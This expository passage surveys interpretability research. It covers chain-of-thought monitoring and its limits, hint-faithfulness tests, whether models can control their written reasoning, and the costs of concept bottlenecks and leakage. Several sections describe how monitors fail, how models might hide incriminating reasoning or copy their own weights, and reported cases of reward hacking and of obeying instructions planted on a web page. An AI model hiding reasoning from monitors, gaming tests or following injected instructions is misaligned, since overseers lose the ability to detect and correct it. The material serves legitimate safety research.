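Language models also have a channel that people can read without a lens. Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model writes out its working, sometimes at great length. This text, called its chain of thought, becomes part of the input the model uses to produce its answer. An overseer can read the chain of thought directly or have a second model, the monitor, read it and flag anything suspicious.

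Chain of thought is partly a built bottleneck and partly an emergent one. The architecture makes the bottleneck narrow, because only the token the model has just written passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. The text is readable because developers train models on human writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how models came to rely on written reasoning for hard problems in two stages. Researchers first discovered that ordinary language models did better when prompted to think out loud. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, rewarding good final answers and mostly leaving the reasoning unsupervised.

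The second stage matters for oversight because it allows the reasoning to contain things that training would penalise in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. When an ordinary model is prompted to reason, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. In a reasoning model, training shapes the reasoning mainly by whether it leads to a rewarded answer, much as it shapes internal activations.

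Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, attribute the readability of written reasoning to a "natural language prior". A model that has learned to predict human writing has to use words roughly as people do, and it starts out using them that way in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards the text for being useful, whether or not it is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think reinforcement learning has so far shaped the text less than pretraining did.

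Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, base their definition of an interpretable bottleneck on this history. Text counts if the model learned its tokens from human material, nobody has since added tokens or vectors without such an origin, and nobody has changed the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Under this definition, a natural language autoencoder's descriptions don't count if training has strongly optimised them to encode activations, but a chain of thought still counts if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a definition that people can apply before training a model, but it means an overseer has to check legibility separately.

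### Why long calculations have to be written down

A transformer produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. Attention lets each layer read what lower layers computed at earlier tokens. Layer 20 at the current token can use what layer 19 computed at the previous one, but not anything from layer 40. A result from layer 40 can reach layer 20 only if the model writes it as a token and takes that token back in as input at the first layer.

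Suppose a task is to scramble a number a thousand times, applying the same rule to each result, with no shortcut. If the model's layers can fit ten rounds into one forward pass, it needs about a hundred passes, and each pass after the first has to start from a value that an earlier one wrote down. A wider model could process many such numbers in parallel, but it would still complete only ten rounds per pass on each.

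Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this limit as "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count once. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because the additions can be done in pairs. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

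where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. But if the model reasons for 10,000 tokens, it can perform a chain of up to about 49 million operations, with a readable token at least every 4,920.

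For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds, because the same computation might be arranged with less depth. No open chain-of-thought model that Sheffield and colleagues examined has a depth above 17,000. If a model fed its final vector back to the first layer instead of a token, depth would keep adding up throughout its reasoning. Complexity theorists believe that shallow circuits cannot solve some problems, including a standard form of planning, which suggests that a model would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. Depth measures only how much unwritten reasoning a model could do, not how much it does.

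### What a token can carry and what goes around it

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an example model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token can carry at most log₂ 151,936 ≈ 17.2 bits. The model's residual stream has 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, they could hold 32,768 bits, about 1,900 times as much as one token.

Most tokens carry far less information than the maximum because they are predictable. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that the open model Qwen3-32B assigns a 99.89% probability to "Okay" at the start of its reasoning, so the first token carries about a hundredth of a bit. But capacity adds up over a long text, as it does with captions, and a thousand tokens could hold around 17,000 bits.

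The written reasoning is still not a strict bottleneck, because the model can attend to the prompt at every step. It can also attend to its internal states at earlier tokens, which can hold results that don't appear in the text. While the model writes "Okay", its middle layers may already be processing the question, and later tokens can use the results.

A developer could delete all these internal states, and the model would rebuild them from the prompt and the reasoning so far. A person reading the same text can't do this, so they see everything that goes into the unwritten computation but not the computation itself. The limit on depth still applies, because information in the internal states can move only upwards through the layers. However many tokens the unwritten computation spans, no chain of steps within it can be longer than one forward pass allows.

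A model can do quite a lot of thinking in a single pass without writing anything down, such as the short sums that Claude works out in the J-space. Chain of thought therefore carries only some of a model's thinking, and the case for monitoring it depends on which kinds of thinking have to be written out.

### Reasoning that a task needs and reasoning that accompanies it

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, give two reasons to expect a model to reveal its plans. The first is necessity, because on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can understand that text by default. The most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably require planning ahead and avoiding detection. If a model cannot do all of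 that planning internally, some of it has to appear in the text.

The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack", and one that fell for instructions planted on a web page wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Korbak and colleagues don't know how many such cases are due to necessity rather than propensity, which affects how long monitoring is likely to work. A model might lose the habit if it learned that someone was reading, or if developers penalised long reasoning, but it would still have to write down any reasoning it couldn't do otherwise.

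They also acknowledge that the argument from necessity has limits. A model might do the incriminating part of its reasoning internally and write down only the rest. Some dangerous actions may need hardly any reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with important tasks. In either case, a harmless-looking chain of thought would be weak evidence of safety.

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues used the same distinction to explain why monitoring had failed in earlier experiments. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), they argued that the models in those experiments could have answered without writing anything, so the text may have justified an answer the models had already computed. On tasks that models could do well only by reasoning in writing, Emmons and colleagues found that the models struggled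 to evade a monitor and still succeed at the task. Bürger and colleagues later showed that monitoring can fail even when the written reasoning is necessary.

### How much a monitor can gain from the text

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out what has to be true for the reasoning to help at all. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the model's output. Y is now a property of the output that the monitor must predict, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

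0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is what the reasoning reveals about the property beyond what the prompt already reveals. The formula uses natural logarithms, so one bit counts as about 0.69. If the reasoning reveals only 0.02 of these units, no monitor can gain more than 20 percentage points from it.

What the reasoning reveals about the output as a whole divides into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

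The first part is information about the property, and the second is information about everything else in the output. Since neither can be negative, a monitor can gain from the reasoning only if I(O; Z | X) is above zero, but a value above zero doesn't guarantee a gain. Suppose a model picks one of two programming languages at random and, independently, cheats half the time. If the model mentions only the language in its reasoning, I(O; Z | X) is one bit, but all of it is in the second part, and the monitor still has to guess about the cheating. If the model mentions only whether it will cheat, I(O; Z | X) is again one bit, and the monitor's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

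The condition is much weaker than the one for a strict bottleneck, since it only requires something relevant to appear in the reasoning. Even a justification that a model writes after reaching a decision internally can meet it. Such text explains the decision poorly, but it could still be a good warning because it may predict what the model will do.

Real monitors fall short of an ideal monitor in two ways. A monitor may misunderstand the reasoning and predict the wrong output, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. It may also predict the right output but fail to recognise it as cheating, which they call elicitation error. They think elicitation error is currently the bigger problem, because models are not very good at hiding messages in their text. A model that monitors itself has no information gap, because it interprets the reasoning the same way it did when writing the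 output.

The theory covers only properties that someone could judge from the prompt and the output. Overseers often want to know facts about the model itself, such as whether it knows that it is being tested, and Anwar and colleagues are unsure whether the theory extends to these.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

The best-known measurements test whether a model's reasoning mentions something that influenced its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or metadata that lists A as correct. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1. When reinforcement learning made models exploit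 hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

These rates are low, but older kinds of models were probably worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

Young extended the test to 12 open models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. The rate also depends on how acknowledgements are identified. In separate work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. This can't explain the whole range between models, but small differences between them probably mean little. A keyword search found acknowledgements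 in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an overseer who read only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

Researchers disagree about how much such failures matter. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating chain of thought as an explanation and estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought do so, including 16 of 42 on medical AI. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that the hint test is too strict. It argues that failing to mention a hint makes the reasoning unfaithful only if a model's computation can be turned neatly into a step-by-step account, which there is little reason to expect of a transformer.

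The difficulty of the hints matters too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated part of Anthropic's experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It found that models could use the original hints it tested without writing anything, so they had no need to mention them. METR therefore wrote 131 kinds of clue, some of which were hard to decipher. One was a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta, with an instruction to add 4 to the solution. METR attached the clues to maths problems that the models always got wrong without them, and whose answers were whole numbers that would be hard to guess.

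In 21,272 runs where a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which it plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's, since a model that claimed to have seen a calculation in a dream would pass if it then worked through it. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models did not reliably give one, even with hard clues.

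METR also gave the problem, the reasoning and the answer to a monitor that had not seen the clue. The monitor detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. It did almost as well when the clues were trivial, which is a good reason to judge reasoning by what a monitor can infer from it instead of by what the model admits. But the setup probably made detection easier. The models could not solve the problems without the clues, so their reasoning would often contain a failed attempt followed by an unexplained correct answer. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and that prompt may have made them more likely to disclose it. A model that cheated on a task within its abilities might leave less evidence in its reasoning.

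### Scores for monitorability

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of tests of what a monitor can infer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe three types. Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change was made. In process tests, the monitor has to identify the steps a model took to reach a correct answer. In outcome-property tests, it has to predict some feature of the response.

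The main score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that catches 90% of the real cases and leaves 80% of the innocent ones unflagged scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

In an intervention test, a model that saw a hint might have found the answer without it, so the test estimates the smallest share of successes that must be due to the hint. Suppose a model gets a question right 20% of the time without the hint and 80% with it. At least (80 − 20)/80 = 75% of the successes with the hint are then due to it. If the monitor flags 60% of those successes as due to the hint, its sensitivity is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. Sensitivity is capped at 1, so flagging more than 75% doesn't raise it further. The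 estimate applies to a set of responses and doesn't show whether the hint influenced any particular one.

Chance can also make a hint look more influential than it is. To reduce this risk, the testers in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's tests to a new model, sample 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without it. They also use separate responses to select questions and to score them, since otherwise they would tend to select questions where luck had exaggerated the effect.

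These tests take a lot of sampling. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a less demanding check, in which a language model rates the reasoning for legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer it includes). These scores can differ widely. After Anwar and colleagues trained a small model on coding problems that it could cheat on, its reasoning scored 4 out of 4 for legibility but only 0.8 for coverage, so a monitor would have learned little from reading it.

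Good scores for one model may not carry over to the next. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported a substantial decline with GPT-6 Astra.

### How far models can control what they write

All these tests would be less reassuring if a model could freely control its written reasoning. Yueh-Han and colleagues tested this in 2026 by giving models ordinary instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. Asking models to deceive a monitor would have been a poor test, because a failure might only mean that they did not try. According to Van Deventer and colleagues, models mostly failed to follow the ordinary instructions in their reasoning but readily followed them in their answers. Larger models had more control.

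Van Deventer and colleagues ran eight tests of this kind, including numbering every sentence and writing in capitals. Average compliance was about 3% for OLMo-3.1-32B and 8% for Qwen3-32B, but 50% for the much larger GLM-5.2. In four tests where a single word could break the rule, about 98% of the failures came at the first word. The instructions made compliant openings more likely in the two smaller models, but the combined probability of such openings stayed below 0.25%. Low scores may therefore reflect a fixed habit of starting with "Okay" more than an inability to write differently, so they are less reassuring than they first appear.

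The kind of control a model has over its reasoning also matters. Across twelve models, those that were good at leaving things out of their reasoning tended to be somewhat worse at adding things or changing the style. They were also often harder to monitor, while models that were better at adding or restyling tended to be easier to monitor. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the ability to leave things out separately, because an average over all the tests could hide it.

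## What each route costs in accuracy and compute

Rudin's evidence that readable models need not be less accurate came mostly from tables of data. For networks that work on images or text, researchers who build in a readable layer have had to measure how it affects accuracy. Researchers who look for a readable bottleneck in a trained model don't change its training, so the model keeps its accuracy, but they must run tests afterwards and repeat them for every new model.

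### Why incomplete concepts cost accuracy

Koh and colleagues compared their concept bottleneck models with an ordinary network in 2020 and found that which was more accurate depended on the task. On knee X-rays, the sequential and joint models had a typical error of about 0.42 grades, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.44. On bird photographs, the ordinary network misclassified about 17.5%, the joint model 20%, and the sequential and independent models 24%.

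A concept bottleneck can lose accuracy because it gets the concepts wrong, or because the concepts say too little even when they are right. Too little information puts a ceiling on any strict bottleneck:

best possible accuracy = Σ_c p(c) × max_y p(y | c)

For each combination of concepts c, the model can do no better than give the most common answer y. If 10% of all birds fit a description that two species share in a ratio of 3 to 2, the model will get at least 4% of all birds wrong, even if it predicts every concept correctly. In Koh's bird experiments, wrongly predicted concepts probably caused more errors than shared descriptions did. The recorded attributes are the same for every bird of a species, so they nearly identify the species, but the model gets 3% of them wrong, or three or four of the 112 attributes in an average photograph.

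Knab and colleagues attribute the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability mainly to an incomplete set of concepts. Designers can improve accuracy by adding concepts or making the final stage more complex, but either change makes the model harder to interpret.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes using artificial data whose true rule they knew. Their images show two types of fictional robot, which differ in features such as foot shape. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A standard concept bottleneck with all seven relevant concepts classified 84.5% correctly, rising to 91.8% after a simulated user corrected at most one concept per robot. The bottleneck's lower initial accuracy therefore came from misread concepts, especially the presence of knees, which it detected no better than chance.

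The researchers then replaced the foot-shape concept with six specific types of foot, the ones an annotator would have seen in the training images. In the test, 40% of the robots had other types of feet. The bottleneck's accuracy was 77.6%, and rose to only 85.7% when the user corrected every concept. With those corrections, it classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet correctly, and 77% of the others. The user couldn't correct the remaining difference because the list had no concept for the unfamiliar feet.

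Correction also requires a reliable person. When a simulated expert was right about each concept 80% of the time, correcting every concept in the complete set brought the bottleneck model to 86% accuracy, still below the ordinary network.

Some later designs seem to avoid the loss, but the models tested were relying on leakage through their graded concept scores. One design that trains its concepts and its answers together scored 83.8% on the robots with concepts that another model had labelled automatically. When the user corrected up to one concept per robot, accuracy fell to 66.2%. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount when Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the models' graded scores with the models' own yes-or-no answers. People accept lower accuracy from a concept bottleneck largely so that they can correct its concepts, and these models lose their extra accuracy when that happens. It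 is therefore fairer to compare an ordinary network with the accuracy that remains when the concepts carry only what their labels say.

Concepts can also let a model decide more cases without human help. In another test, models checked pictures of Sudoku boards and passed uncertain ones to a person. When the models had to be 99% accurate on the boards they decided themselves, the concept bottleneck could decide about 80% of all boards and the ordinary network less than 3%. The task strongly favored the bottleneck because its 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, encode the rule that the ordinary network has to learn.

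Published accuracies on real photographs have risen quickly. In a comparison that Cagliyan and colleagues compiled, concept bottleneck models from 2023 scored between 58.6% and 66.8% on the 200 bird species, and the best from 2026 scored 86.7%. But the best recent models also use stronger image networks, and the comparison includes no ordinary classifier built on the same networks, so it doesn't show how much the accuracy gap between bottleneck models and ordinary classifiers has narrowed. The team's own model, which classifies from captions alone, scored highest on photographs of food, at 93.7%. It scored 84.2% on flowers, while the others ranged from 94% to 99%, presumably because its captions leave out details that distinguish the flowers.

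### Steerling's scaling experiments

Training a large language model twice, with and without concepts, would be an expensive way to measure their cost. Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models instead and extrapolated. They compared four families: ordinary next-token models, diffusion models, and versions of each with the concept module. For each family they set four compute budgets, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. At each budget they trained four to six models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that the total stayed within 15% of the target. This is an IsoFLOP design. A curve through the results at each budget gives the best model size and its loss L*, which measures how badly the model predicts text. A power law then relates the best losses to compute C:

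L*(C) = a × C^α

For next-token models, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it. The team conclude that the module shifts scaling by a small, fixed offset for each kind of model, and that the penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale.

Madsen and colleagues think these exponents are probably too steep. If they held indefinitely, the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Every model has the same list of concepts, so the module makes up 89% of all parameters when the transformer has about 10 million, but only 4% at 8 billion. The module's large share makes the smallest concept models unusually poor, which exaggerates the improvement with size. A second formula, which allows for a lower limit on loss, has a similar problem. Adding the module to next-token models reduced the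 estimated limit from 1.86 to 1.19. The limit should depend mainly on how unpredictable text is, so these runs were probably too small to locate it.

The compute budgets behind the fits run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without the module and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ with it. These ranges span factors of about 17 and 31, although the team describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets. The formula with a lower limit predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a good prediction for such a large extrapolation, and a plain power law missed by 0.47. The result shows that models with concepts scale predictably, but not how much performance they lose by using concepts. To measure that loss in performance at full size, the team would need an 8-billion-parameter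 model trained on the same data without the module. At that size, they compare Steerling only with other groups' models.

### Steerling against its peers

The six other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling. They averaged 57.8% over seven benchmarks and Steerling averaged 51.6%, which roughly matches the 10% gap the team reported. Among the six, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B scored below Steerling, while OLMo 2 7B scored 67.3%. The gap grew after the team trained Steerling to follow instructions. Steerling then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five similarly trained peers.

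It is hard to say how much of this is due to the concept module, because Steerling also had less compute and the team made mistakes that had little to do with concepts. Late in pretraining they hid too many of the tokens in each text, and the model lost about a quarter of its peak score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They also included too little mathematics and code. Further training repaired much of the damage. A second attempt with the same module might well do better, and one without it might do better still.

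One smaller experiment measures more directly how much a strict bottleneck reduces accuracy. The team trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual, the part of the vector that no concept accounts for. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings on which guessing scores 25%, the model levelled off at about 36% with the residual and 31% without it. Removing the residual therefore eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The team kept the residual, partly because they did not know how the loss in accuracy would grow with scale. Whatever accuracy Steerling lost to its concept module, it would probably have lost a good deal more without the residual.

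Nobody has tried either version at close to the scale of frontier models. Steerling's training used less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

### The cost of labels

Labelling every example by hand for ten concepts takes about ten times as much work as for one. Guide Labs avoided this by having a model label the text. The annotator's main network has 0.6 billion parameters and processed 1.5 trillion tokens. At about two operations per parameter for each token, it used 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or between 2% and 3% of Steerling's training compute. Labelling by machine therefore adds little compute, though this estimate leaves out the work of assembling the concept list. Adding concepts later could mean processing the whole corpus again.

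A longer list would also make the module larger. Each known concept needs one vector to detect it and another to add it to the output, both as wide as the residual stream. At Steerling's width of 4,096, the 33,732 known concepts take about 276 million parameters. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. One million would take 8.2 billion parameters, about as many as the whole model has now, unless they compressed the known concepts as they already compress the unknown ones. Their forecast that the module will fall below 1% of a frontier model assumes the list stays the same length.

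### Codebooks and sparse weights

Tamkin and colleagues describe the loss of performance from their codebooks as modest when they fine-tune the whole network. But the codebooks are large. Each attention head in their 410-million-parameter model works with 64 numbers, so 384 codebooks of 10,000 codes add about 246 million parameters, 60% as many as the model started with. Selecting codes also requires comparing the model's activations with all of them at every token. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) points out that the earlier work left this inefficiency unaddressed and proposes a different layer to reduce it.

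In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a model's whole computation readable, rather than adding a readable layer. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand survived. Each neuron then had few enough connections for a person to follow.

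The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. The one for quotation marks had only nine connections. Another circuit tracked nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and mislead the model.

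At a fixed total size, making a model's weights sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but training still has to compute an update for every weight, including those it then sets back to zero. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion in all. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues call their models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They have begun training sparse models to imitate existing dense ones layer by layer, which might avoid this problem, but the results are preliminary.

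They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this limit and the extra compute as open problems. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used sparse models with about 416 million total weights, but set at most 90% of them to zero. In return for the extra compute, sparse models can be interpreted in unusual detail. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

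### What the finders pay

To fit a J-lens, the software makes one backward pass through the network for every coordinate of the final vector, and repeats this for each prompt. Since these passes don't update any weights, they take about two operations per parameter for each token:

fitting cost ≈ 2 × N × T × d × n

Here N is the number of parameters, T the length of each prompt in tokens, d the width of the residual stream and n the number of prompts. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192, a thousand prompts of 128 tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take over 40,000 times as many. Using 25 prompts, as Nanda and his students did, cuts the compute needed for fitting by a factor of 40 but makes the random error in the average about six times larger.

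Reading costs more if the monitor looks at everything. To rank a vocabulary of V words at one layer, the lens needs about 2d² + 2dV operations, while a model with L layers needs about 24Ld² to process a token. Reading one layer therefore adds a fraction

(d + V) / (12 × L × d)

In a model with 80 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000, reading one layer with the J-lens adds 1.7% to the model's compute. Reading the whole band where Gurnee and colleagues found useful contents, about 43 layers at this depth, would add roughly 75%. A monitor that looks only for a thousand chosen words can use J-lens vectors computed in advance, and tracking those words at five layers would add less than 0.1%. Such a monitor should use the raw scores, because softmax over a short list makes the probabilities of the listed words add up to 1, so some would look likely even in a conversation unrelated to any of them.

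Checking whether the lens can be trusted on a particular model takes more work than fitting it. Nanda's students could fit one quickly, but when some of their swaps failed on Qwen, they couldn't be sure why. Someone has to write test questions with known intermediate steps, run the swaps and interpret the failures, then repeat much of this when the model changes. Builders have to test their models too. Guide Labs found that many of Steerling's rarer concepts didn't respond to steering. But a builder who keeps the same concepts can reuse the tests on the next model, while a finder may first have to work out what there is to test.

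### The monitorability tax

Developers get readable reasoning as a by-product of training, but keeping it readable may have a downside, which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI called a "monitorability tax" in 2025. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions might improve its behaviour at first, but could also teach it to hide them. A developer who avoids training on the reasoning in this way gives up whatever improvement the penalty would have brought.

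Guan and colleagues later described a version of the tax measured in extra compute. They found that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason for longer. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be as capable and easier to monitor, but it would use more compute overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and a model with 25 billion needs 8,000. At two operations per parameter for each token, the large model uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and the small one 4 × 10¹⁴, so the tax is 100%.

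Developers already use most of the compute that goes into written reasoning to get better answers, whether or not anyone monitors it. Monitoring takes additional compute, because a second model of the same size needs about as many operations to read the text as the first needed to write it. A smaller monitor needs proportionally fewer. Keeping reasoning readable could require a much larger sacrifice if someone found a way for models to reason better without words, because a developer who wanted readable reasoning would then have to forgo the better model.

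| Route | What people pay | When they pay | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck for images | Concept labels, and accuracy if the concepts are incomplete | Before and during training, and whenever a person makes corrections | ImageNet, with 1,000 categories |
| Caption bottleneck | A captioning model, and any visual detail the captions omit | At every use | ImageNet |
| Concept module in a language model | Labels for the training text, 4% of parameters, and an unmeasured loss of capability at full size | Before and during training, with a small cost at every use | 8 billion parameters |
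| Codebooks | Fine-tuning, large code tables and some accuracy | During fine-tuning and at every use | 410 million parameters |
| Sparse weights | Much more compute for the same capability | During training and at every use | About 416 million weights, including zeros |
| J-lens | A short fitting run, and researchers' time for validation | After training, again for each new model, with a small cost at every use | Claude Opus 4.5, and a rough lens for an open model with 397 billion parameters |
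| Written reasoning | Longer reasoning, a monitor, and training methods that developers give up | During training and at every use | Frontier reasoning models |

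## Information that leaks through or around built bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model without a side channel, the scores are a strict bottleneck, but they may carry more information than the concepts they are named for. Someone who reads "bone spurs: yes" learns one bit, while the second stage receives a number with several decimal places. If the extra digits affect the answer, a person can read every concept and still not know what the answer depends on.

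*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Training therefore rewards the model for encoding signs of spread in its grade score. A doctor who corrects that score also erases those signs, so the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to grade.

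When a score carries information about the answer beyond what its own concept provides, Parisini and colleagues call this concepts-task leakage. When it carries extra information about other concepts, they call it interconcept leakage. In many designs, information can also bypass the scores through a side channel, and tests of the scores will not detect this.

### One score that gives away the class

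Suppose a model must sort objects into four equally likely classes, and its only concept is true of classes 1 and 2.

| Class | True concept | Score | Score rounded at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | yes | 0.85 | yes |
| 3 | no | 0.15 | no |
| 4 | no | 0.05 | no |

The rounded scores all match the true concept, so the model's concept accuracy is perfect. But each class has its own score, and the second stage can learn to name the class from it. The class has an entropy of 2 bits. The true concept supplies 1 of them and the score supplies both. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of Parisini and colleagues expresses the excess as a fraction of the label's entropy:

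CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where cᵢ is the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ is the model's score for it and y is the correct answer. Here CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Rounding the score before the second stage receives it removes the leak, but the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, because the second stage now has to guess between two classes.

The leak also interferes with corrections. Suppose an object belongs to class 2, the model has correctly detected the concept, and a user confirms it by setting the concept's score to 1. The closest score the second stage has learned is 0.95, so it will probably change its answer from the correct "class 2" to "class 1".

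Now add a second concept, true of classes 1 and 3, with a score that is always exactly 0 or 1. The two true concepts are independent, but the first score still gives away the class and therefore the second concept. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures this:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

In this case it is 1/√(2 × 1) − 0, or about 0.71. Together the two concepts identify the class, so rounding no longer reduces accuracy. Without rounding, however, the second stage can determine the class from the first score without using the second concept. If it does, correcting the second concept has no effect.

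Both formulas contain only the named variables, so a model with perfectly clean concept scores would get zero on both, even if its answers came entirely from a side channel.

### The first demonstrations, and a test with random words

Two teams demonstrated leakage in 2021. One of them, Margeloiu and colleagues, used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a score. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports that they showed a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on features specific to that concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds that joint and sequential training tended to put extra information into the scores. Independent training did better, but the maps still often marked parts of the image with no sensible connection to the concept.

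Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded scores can give a second stage information about other concepts or the answer. Parisini and colleagues report that they also found that sequential training leaks about as much as joint training. This matters for label-free designs, which usually compute the concept scores first and then train a final layer on them.

A more recent test shows that the concept names in such designs can have little effect on accuracy. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, built a label-free classifier whose concepts were 60 phrases picked at random from a dictionary. It correctly classified 89.2% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Similar models with 60 concepts chosen for the task reached about 91%. The underlying image network describes each photograph with 512 numbers, and each phrase's score is a weighted sum of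 them. With enough different sums, the final layer can recover the information needed to classify the photograph, whatever the phrases mean. Even with concepts chosen for the task, one of these models recognised a cat partly by "side doors" and "vehicle body paint".

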